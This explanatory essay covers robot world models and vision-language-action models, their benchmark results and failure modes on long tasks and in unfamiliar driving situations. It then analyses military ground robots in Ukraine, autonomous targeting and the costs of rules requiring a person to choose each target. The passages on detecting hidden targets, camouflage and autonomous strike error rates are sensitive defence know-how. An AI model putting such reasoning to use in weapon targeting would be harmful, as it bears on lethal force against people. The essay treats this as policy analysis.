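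If *c* is 10, the hard push is the better choice under the same predictions. A better world model would predict the distances and probabilities more accurately, but somebody would still have to decide how bad a broken mug is.

Planning also tends to turn up cases where the model is wrong. Suppose the software considers 1,000 bad plans, and the model has a one in 200 chance of wrongly predicting a good result for each. If those errors are independent, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one bad plan looks good, and the planner may choose it over a plan that works. Considering more plans can therefore make the robot's choice worse if the model is not accurate enough.

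### Pixels and features

Some world models predict every pixel of the next frame, while others predict a compressed description of it. Two systems from 2025 illustrate the difference.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates pixels, turning a written description into a scene that a user can move through for a few minutes at 24 frames a second. Each frame is 1,280 by 720 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 2.8 million numbers. A person watching can notice if a chair disappears, and developers can use such scenes to train or test other software. But the model must also compute details that do not affect the task, such as the pattern on a carpet.

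Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from video. It learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting the features of hidden parts of each clip. Researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach a version of it how a robot arm's movements change those features. To give the arm a task, they supplied a photograph of the desired result. A planner then searched for the action that the model predicted would produce features closest to the photograph's.

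Planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video. Sixteen seconds is still too slow to catch a falling mug. Compression can also remove important details, such as a thin wire across the table, and an engineer cannot tell just by looking at the features whether they include the wire.

### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model does not need to compare plans. It learns

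*π*(*a* | *o*, *l*),

the probability of a movement *a*, given camera images *o* and an instruction *l*. It usually learns by imitating recordings of people operating a robot. World-action models, a newer type, combine the two approaches by predicting future images and movements together.

Hand-built control software divides a task among separate programs. When a robot moves a metal bracket, one program finds the bracket in the image, another uses a stored 3D model to work out where to grip it, and a third computes a path around obstacles. Rules specify what to do if the grip slips. Engineers can test each part separately and find the one at fault. However, they have to write new code for each task, and the rules cover only the problems they thought of.

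Developers using a vision-language-action model collect new data instead of writing new rules. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that a version of its model small enough to run on the robot could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several methods on a two-armed robot. In the harder of two object-selection tests, GPT-6 Astra steered the arms from camera images and succeeded 90 per cent of the time, while hand-built control software succeeded 30 per cent of the time. When Astra could only choose from ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded only 25 per cent of the time, even on the simpler test. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on seeing the scene and shaping its own movements. The 30 per cent figure comes from one control program, and other engineers might have written a better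 one. Each of Astra's attempts cost about $5.

Many humanoid robots use two models. A reasoning model plans the job, and a vision-language-action model turns the plan into low-level commands (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*, 2026).

Reasoning in words takes time and does not always help. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, tested a driving model called SimLingo with and without the text it normally generates before acting. The text improved driving on 14.5 per cent of simulated routes, made it worse on 23.6 per cent and had no clear effect on the rest. They then added a small network that decides, frame by frame, whether the model should generate text. The success rate rose from 67.3 to 76.2 per cent, and the average delay fell from 1.4 to 0.55 seconds. A simulator can pause while the model computes, but on a real road a car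 at 50 km/h would travel 19 m in 1.4 seconds and 8 m in 0.55.

### Why long tasks are hard

If a robot completes each step of a task with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. A robot that succeeds at 99 per cent of steps therefore finishes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that one failure ruins the task. A robot that notices a dropped bracket can pick it up again. Let *q* be the chance that a step fails and *d* the share of failures that the robot notices and can try to put right. If it gets one more attempt, with the same chance of failure, it finishes the task with probability

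(1 − *q*(1 − *d*) − *dq*²)ⁿ.

With *q* at 1 per cent and 100 steps, this gives:

| Failures the robot notices and can retry | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| All | 99% |

Catching nine failures in ten is about as useful as making every step ten times more reliable. But *d* also depends on whether the robot can undo the failures it catches. If it notices 90 per cent of its failures but can't undo half of those, because they involve broken glass, for example, *d* is only 45 per cent, and the robot finishes 57 per cent of its tasks.

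Developers are now building models to do this checking. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a reasoning model that can verify whether a step succeeded and suggest a correction. In tests of finding the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was 91.3 per cent accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. At 30 ml a second, stopping that late would add about 29 ml of coffee, which would be harmless in a large jug but would overflow a full cup.

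A retry is also less useful if the robot repeats the same mistake. 新智元's Chinese article *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes simulated tests in which researchers removed parts of a robot's control system one at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the success rate at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent, and the average time rose from 33 to 58 minutes. Without a record of earlier attempts, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in two of four layouts, instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement. Four layouts are too few to estimate a success rate, but these failures show why the formula's assumption that each attempt is independent can be too optimistic.

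Training by imitation also provides few examples of recovery from mistakes, because people who demonstrate a task rarely make them. A small error can put the robot's arm in a position that no demonstrator showed it, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

Driving models also do much worse on long routes. The improved model from Ling and colleagues had a driving score of 90.6 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes, but only 36 on Longest6 v2, which has long ones. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. On the long routes, the model covered 84 per cent of the distance on average, so most of the loss came from infractions. Another model, HiP-AD, fell from 86.8 to 7. The benchmarks also differ in their traffic situations, so length may not explain the whole difference.

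### Robots in factories and simulators

Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a trial with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, the model controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the US company Apptronik, while a reasoning model kept track of the job. The trial ran on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a success rate of 96 per cent. It adds that the trial was a proof of concept and that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, their duration or the pace of the line.

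The precision of the 96 per cent success rate depends on the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to almost 100 per cent, but if it succeeded in 480 of 500, the range is only about 94 to 98 per cent. It is also unclear what counted as one success. If the figure applies to single brackets, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container without an error only 66 per cent of the time. If it applies to whole containers of ten, the robot handled 99.6 per cent of brackets correctly.

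Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said a few weeks of extra training had improved performance significantly, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real production lines. This is good evidence that developers can quickly prepare a general model for a particular factory job, but much weaker evidence that the same robot could start work in an unfamiliar factory without that preparation.

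The previous version, from July, was much better at some manual tasks than others. In Google's own figures, reproduced in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, it unscrewed a light bulb 92 per cent of the time but screwed one in only 36 per cent. Screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the robot has to align the thread first. Google says that version 2.5 raised success rates by 30 to 100 per cent over an earlier baseline, depending on the task. If those are relative gains over the July version, even a doubling would raise the success rate for screwing in a bulb to only 72 per cent.

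General-purpose language models have had less preparation for particular jobs. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine of them on ten household and light industrial tasks, using a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. In effect, each model wrote its own control software. For each task, it had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

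The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of the other 60 episodes, or 35 per cent. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

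The results show that a model can learn to control an unfamiliar body from very little practice. They also show that a task most people find easier can be harder for the model, which did better with an abacus than with laundry. The test was simulated, so it cannot establish how well the code would work on a real G1, whose motors and cameras may behave differently.

Tests on real robots show similar progress. On Ember-0, a benchmark that gives two-armed robots 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

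Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in one year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months, so it is risky to assume that today's failures will last. But 80 per cent is a low standard for unsupervised work, because a robot that just meets it would complete five tasks in a row only 33 per cent of the time.

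### Driving in unfamiliar situations

None of these scores measures how much worse a robot performs when a familiar task changes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures this for driving software in CARLA, a widely used simulator. It uses 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same stretch of road and the same traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other a new version of it, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. There are 17 types of new situation.

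Because only one thing differs within each pair, the loss from distribution shift is easy to calculate:

relative drop = (success on familiar routes − success on changed routes) / success on familiar routes.

The drop averaged 22.8 per cent across seven learned models. In absolute terms, their average success rate fell from 63 to 48 per cent. The table shows five of these models and a program with hand-written rules.

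| Driving software | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The comparison with the hand-written program is unfair to the learned models. The simulator gives the program the exact position of every object, and Gerstenecker and colleagues extended its rules to cover the new situations. Its score mainly shows that the changed routes can be driven. PlanT 2.0 also receives exact positions, yet its success rate fell the most, so better cameras would not have prevented its failures.

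Language training did not reliably help either. SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, had the second-largest drop. Orion, which also uses a language model, had the smallest drop, but it already failed almost half of the familiar routes.

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four models that did best on familiar routes, using a score that combines success with driving quality. Scores fell by an average of 7.2 per cent when the models only had to slow down or stop for something that looked new, and by about 34 per cent when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles. The drop was 53.6 per cent when the situation called for behaviour that was rare in their training, such as waiting behind pedestrians or stopping at a completely blocked road.

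Many of these failures look like shortcut learning. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 when driving around a construction site, but zero after the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign, even though it still received the sign's exact position. All four models also fell from nearly perfect scores to zero when the road was blocked by a wall, which usually had a photograph of a road printed on it. TransFuser++ drove into the wall despite having lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance.

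The models received new sensor data throughout each drive, so they had many chances to correct themselves. On one blocked road, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in its way but still planned to continue at full speed. This violates the earlier retry formula's assumption that a robot responds sensibly to problems it notices.

The 22.8 per cent figure applies only to the seven models tested in a simulator. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not expect their results to transfer directly to real roads, but they argue that software must handle changes in CARLA before anyone can trust it to handle changes in the real world. The benchmark also did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini Robotics 2.5, which learned from much broader data, so their performance might drop less.

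Planning with a world model could prevent some of these crashes. If the model predicts that driving on will cause a collision, the planner can choose to stop, even if no demonstration included a blocked road. But this works only if the prediction is right. A world model trained on the same simulated roads might predict that the road in the photograph continues, and the planner would then choose to drive into the wall.

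## Which limits loosen as robots improve

A driving model that fails on blocked roads in a simulator may still be useful to an army that sends supplies down the same track every night. Ukraine already moves much of its front-line freight by robot. *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) reports that ground robots made 7,511 supply and evacuation trips in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, an increase of about 19 per cent a month. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) reports an October total of 31,398.

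People steer most of these robots remotely, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), so the counts measure the spread of remote control, not autonomy. Remote control already provides the main benefit, which War on the Rocks describes as sparing people hours of exposure. Autonomy would mostly save operators' time. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes one robot that made 18 trips in a month and was moving for 88.5 hours, or 4.9 hours per trip. If all of October's trips had taken that long, steering them would have occupied nearly 1,000 full-time operators.

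### Combat use and trials

A co-founder of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, said in July 2026 that "a very small number" had combat roles, though combat missions were increasing every month (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used "small numbers" in combat roles*).

CSIS dates Ukraine's first attack without infantry to December 2024, when dozens of ground robots and FPV drones destroyed Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi. Operators controlled all of them remotely. After one such assault, soldiers still had to enter the position to secure it, according to 404 Media. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reported that 28 remotely controlled robots with grenade launchers attacked near Lyman in November 2026. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes how Russian drones defeated the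 robots.

Self-driving robots have also reached combat, but only on a few known missions. In late November, a Ukrainian National Guard regiment said that one of its robots had driven nearly 20 km without human intervention, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*. Days later, the manufacturer Tencore claimed that its own robots were first, after its software drove them on a 17-hour front-line route. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, notes that three weeks earlier the company had called its first combat mission only "maybe" the world's first. Neither the regiment nor the manufacturer is a neutral source, but similar reports from two separate groups are better evidence than one.

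Humanoid robots are still in trials. In February 2026, the US startup Foundation Future Industries sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine, where they mainly did logistical work in dangerous areas, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) reports that their control software builds on the company's own world models, which learn from video and simulation. Few published sources link world models to a military robot, and this one describes the method without giving results.

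Accounts conflict on whether the trials involved weapons. Ukranews' *Ukraine receives Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots for testing at front* said the robots would not hold weapons yet, while ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) shows one loading a mortar. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says in humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* that a US pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them, and that testing in Ukraine includes "weaponization". None of these accounts describes a humanoid shooting at anyone. Foundation told Euronews that humanoids may become weapons by 2027 (*When will humanoid robots go to war?*, 2026).

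There is less evidence on armed legged robots. Robot Today's *Unmanned Ground Vehicles* mentions $3,000 robot dogs in Chinese army exercises on urban warfare. These exercises show that the army is interested, but not that the machines would survive a battle.

### Small and hidden targets

Better prediction can make faint targets easier to detect. If the noise in each video frame is independent, adding *n* frames improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √*n*, so 16 frames make a target stand out four times as clearly. At 12 frames a second this takes 1.3 seconds, during which a truck crossing the view at 40 km/h moves about 15 m. At a distance of 1 km, that is about 40 pixels in the wide-angle camera described earlier. Adding the frames unshifted would smear the truck, but software that predicts its path can shift each frame so that the truck's images line up. A world model could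 also predict where a truck will reappear after driving behind a barn.

However, prediction cannot recover information that never reached the camera. A model trained mostly on camouflage nets with trucks under them will predict a truck under the next net. If an enemy hides 10 trucks under nets and puts up another 40 empty nets, software that relies on this prediction will be wrong about 40 of the 50 nets. A drone could fly closer to look, but this drains its battery and exposes it to fire.

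### Unfamiliar terrain

Snow or an unusual viewing angle can disrupt the terrain matching that drones use when they lack satellite navigation. A generative model could redraw the stored map as it would look under snow from the drone's height, giving the software an image closer to what the drone sees. On the ground, a model that predicts how a surface will behave could steer a robot away from soft ground at the edge of a road.

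Ukraine's 20 km drive was a weaker test of this ability than its distance suggests. Before the mission, soldiers scanned the route with a laser sensor and built a three-dimensional model of it, according to UNITED24 Media. The robot still had to recognise terrain and detect obstacles, but it had this model and a predetermined route to follow. Shellfire can make such a model out of date. If shells block the route once every two days on average, the chance that it is still clear after *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/2), which is 61 per cent after one day and 22 per cent after three.

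Scanning suits supply and evacuation routes, because armies use them repeatedly and control at least one end. It is much less useful for an attack, because soldiers can't carry a laser scanner up to an enemy trench. An attacking robot would have to cross ground that no one has scanned, and unfamiliar obstacles lowered the driving models' scores by about a third in the Fail2Drive tests.

### Opponents who adapt

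Artificial training images could help developers retrain software faster when an enemy changes its camouflage. In the earlier example, developers needed 10 days to respond to new paint. If they could generate images of the new pattern and respond in two days, an enemy who repainted every 30 days would leave the software out of date 7 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent. Developers could also train the software on generated images of disguises that the enemy has not tried yet.

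But the enemy can use the same tools. An army that captures a drone with unencrypted software can test thousands of simulated disguises against it and paint its trucks with the most effective one. Artificial images also reflect what their makers already know, which is why CSIS stresses that recognition models need continuous data from the real battlefield.

An enemy may be able to defeat robots without fooling their software. Aerial drones defeated the 28 robots near Lyman. Better recognition might have helped the robots shoot back, but it would not have made them faster or better armoured.

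### Proof from a simulator

An army can run a million simulated missions for less than the cost of a few hundred real ones. If the simulator is accurate, a million runs without a failure would show that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, by the 3/*n* rule.

To check the simulator, testers can fly some missions for real and run the same missions in simulation. A weapon that fails in reality either also fails in the simulation or passes there wrongly. If *p* is the real failure rate, *s* the simulated one and *d* the share of missions that the weapon passes in simulation but fails in reality, then

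*p* ≤ *s* + *d*.

Suppose a weapon completes *n* simulated missions without a failure, and *m* paired missions reveal no wrong passes. The upper bound on *p* is then roughly

3/*n* + 3/*m*.

With a million simulated missions and 300 real ones, that comes to about 1 per cent, the same as with the 300 real missions alone. Extra simulated runs cannot reduce the second term, so they do not prove that a weapon is safer than the real trials show.

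Simulation is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a simulation shows that a drone often misidentifies vehicles at dusk, engineers can fix the fault and run more of their real test flights at dusk. In practice, this would loosen the limit on testing, even though the statistical bound would not change.

Testing a weapon in the same world model used to train it would defeat the purpose of the test. If the model wrongly predicts that people always run away from an approaching robot, the robot will learn to rely on this and still pass its tests. An independent simulator might expose the mistake, unless its makers based it on the same recordings of human behaviour.

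### Power and price

Language models that control robots well tend to run in data centres, which a jammed robot cannot reach. According to RAND, ground robots can either carry the computer on board, which makes each robot more expensive and complex, or depend on a link to a computer elsewhere. Engineers can narrow the performance gap between onboard and data-centre models by training small models to copy large ones, and Google's robot model already has a version that runs on the robot.

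Whether the onboard computer is worth buying depends on how long the robot survives. If a $2,000 computer saves an operator 4.9 hours on each trip, the army pays about $41 per hour saved when the robot lasts 10 trips and about $8 when it lasts 50. Better driving could extend the robot's life, for example by getting it home after the link fails. But its life also depends on how many attack drones the enemy has, and cheaper computing helps the enemy build those too.

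The price of humanoids is harder to justify. The Phantom MK-1 costs about $150,000 and carries about 20 kg, according to Militarnyi, so an army pays $7,500 for each kilogram of capacity. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that its successor, the MK2, carries up to 91 kg and that, according to Pathak, its materials and parts cost half as much. That is a large improvement in less than a year. But wheeled robots also become cheaper as factories make more of them, and Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects economies of scale to favour the simpler machines. Foundation ran short of cash in late October and paid its staff late, so it may struggle to make enough robots to bring its price down.

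### Rough ground

Infantry can climb, jump and wade through obstacles that stop wheels and tracks. Legged robots could overcome this limit if their control software could predict and correct slips, and learned control has improved most visibly in this area. The MK2's software can reportedly learn some operations from 60 demonstrations.

The Ukrainian trials suggest that software is only part of the problem. According to InternetUA, they showed that the MK-1 needed stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up by itself after a fall. It was also not waterproof. If each of its roughly 20 motors has a 99.5 per cent chance of lasting through a mission, all 20 will last only about 90 per cent of the time, and a better world model would not change that figure much.

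Wheeled robots fail in simpler ways. The combat robot in Mukhina's article got stuck in mud near the Russian border until two passing cyclists pulled it out with a rope. Better prediction might have kept it from getting stuck, but once it was, recognising the problem would not have been enough to free it.

### When a rule starts to cost something

Progress is therefore uneven, which matters for a common argument about rules on autonomous weapons:

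1. Rules against full autonomy cost little while machines cannot do the job.
2. Machines are getting better at the job.
3. So the rules will soon have a real cost, and armies will press to relax them.

The cost of a rule that requires a person to choose each target can be written as

cost = *u*(*a* − *ke*),

where *u* is the number of missions on which no person can choose, usually because the link has failed. On those missions, *a* is the share in which the software would hit a proper target and *e* the share in which it would hit a wrong one. The number *k* is how many successful attacks the army would give up to avoid one wrong strike. The table takes 100 missions and sets *k* at 5.

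| Situation | No person can choose | Proper target hit | Wrong target hit | Cost of the rule, in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor software | 30 | 20% | 10% | −9 |
| Finds more targets | 30 | 60% | 10% | 3 |
| Also makes fewer errors | 30 | 60% | 2% | 15 |
| Same software, better links | 10 | 60% | 2% | 5 |

In the first row, the rule helps the army by preventing attacks that would leave it worse off. The first premise is therefore roughly right for such software, and if anything too weak. There is also some direct evidence for it. CSIS concluded in 2025 that Ukraine, which had no formal policy on full autonomy, lacked it mainly because the technology was immature.

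Critics of the first premise reply that rules already shape what gets funded, so they limit development long before a weapon exists. Foundation fits this account. It supports military use of its robots if a person makes the final decision to use force, and its defence work now focuses on logistics, but it does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them. A company with that attitude will build what its customer is allowed to buy, and no one will be able to identify the weapons that a rule prevented.

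On the other hand, the US directive has clearly not deprived autonomy of funding. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had a budget of $225 million when it began in late 2025, and the request for the 2027 fiscal year was about $54 billion, according to CSIS. Much of that may go on drones that people still direct. The directive probably steers funding towards designs with an operator in them, which is a drawback if those designs fail under jamming, but a smaller one than stopping the work.

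The second premise is true of movement but much less certain for choosing targets. In 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation for ground robots, and by the end of 2026 such robots were driving combat missions. But learning to drive round a crater does not help a robot tell a farmer from a fighter, and the public evidence on battlefield recognition does not establish how fast *e* is falling. That rate matters because, in the table, cutting wrong strikes from 10 to 2 per cent adds as much to the rule's disadvantage as tripling the hits on proper targets.

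Armies can also reduce the pressure by improving their communications links. The table's third and last rows assume equally good software, but better communications in the last row reduce the rule's disadvantage by two-thirds. Fibre-optic cables and satellite terminals already provide better links. The conclusion therefore holds only if machines get better at distinguishing targets faster than armies find ways to keep people connected. It will probably hold first at sea or against radars, where civilians are fewer or targets are distinctive, and last in towns.

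### Whether failures would strengthen the rules

Pressure to relax a rule does not always succeed, because a visible accident can create opposing pressure. Accidents may become more common as weapons improve. In the earlier example, an army that launched 1,500 drones a month had one or two serious mistakes. If the weapons became ten times as reliable and the army launched 100 times as many, it would have about 15 serious mistakes a month.

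The US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire after Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. But states left Geneva in November 2026 without agreeing that new rules would be legally binding, even though a Russian drone that apparently chose its own aim point had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia that July. One plausible reason for the difference is that Patriot killed airmen from its own side and from an ally, whose commanders could change the rule the same week, while the victims in Zaporizhzhia had no such influence over Russia. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that friendly fire will tighten rules more reliably than harm to foreign civilians, which many of the rules exist to prevent.

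### Experimenting early or settling limits first

CSIS argues that the United States should start experimenting now, on its own training ranges, before a war forces it to. It writes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is learning from every engagement. It also wants systematic evaluation after each mission, so that the military understands where a system fails before giving it more autonomy. This proposal is far easier to defend than learning in combat because mistakes on a training range need not kill civilians.

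Some of the paper's supporting evidence is weaker. It notes that rescuing the two-person crew of an F-15E lost over Iran in April 2026 took 155 aircraft. This is a good reason to take people out of cockpits, but not an argument for autonomy in particular, since a remotely piloted aircraft would also have had no crew to rescue. Range experiments also leave out the enemy, who may be the main reason a weapon fails. Even lessons from real combat may not apply elsewhere, and War on the Rocks cautions that Ukraine's results with ground robots come from a particular war, fought by an army short of soldiers.

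Fujimoto and Benz (2026) come closer to the opposite view in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that safety research lags critically behind military adoption, and that researchers should help develop ways to verify limits on military AI. Their model is nuclear arms control. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart.

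No comparable measurement exists for software. An inspector could confirm that a drone waits for an operator's approval, and an hour later its owner could install an update that removes the requirement. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge this difficulty and concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now". They point to confidence-building measures, in which states share information about their programmes without agreeing to limits. They also note that AI can change faster than diplomats negotiate, so a treaty might restrict weapons that nobody wants any more.

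A ban on a weapon is easier to agree on before the weapon exists, because few people have a career or a contract that depends on it, but the drafters have to guess what they are banning. After the weapon has proved useful, they can write a precise rule, but the weapon's owners will resist it. With a budget request of $54 billion, the United States is moving quickly towards this later stage.

The army can experiment early and still set early limits if it commits to those limits before the trials begin. It could publish the error rate that would make it abandon a design, the conditions the trials must include and the name of the official who will decide. If officials set the error rate after the trials, they would already know which rate would allow their weapon to pass.
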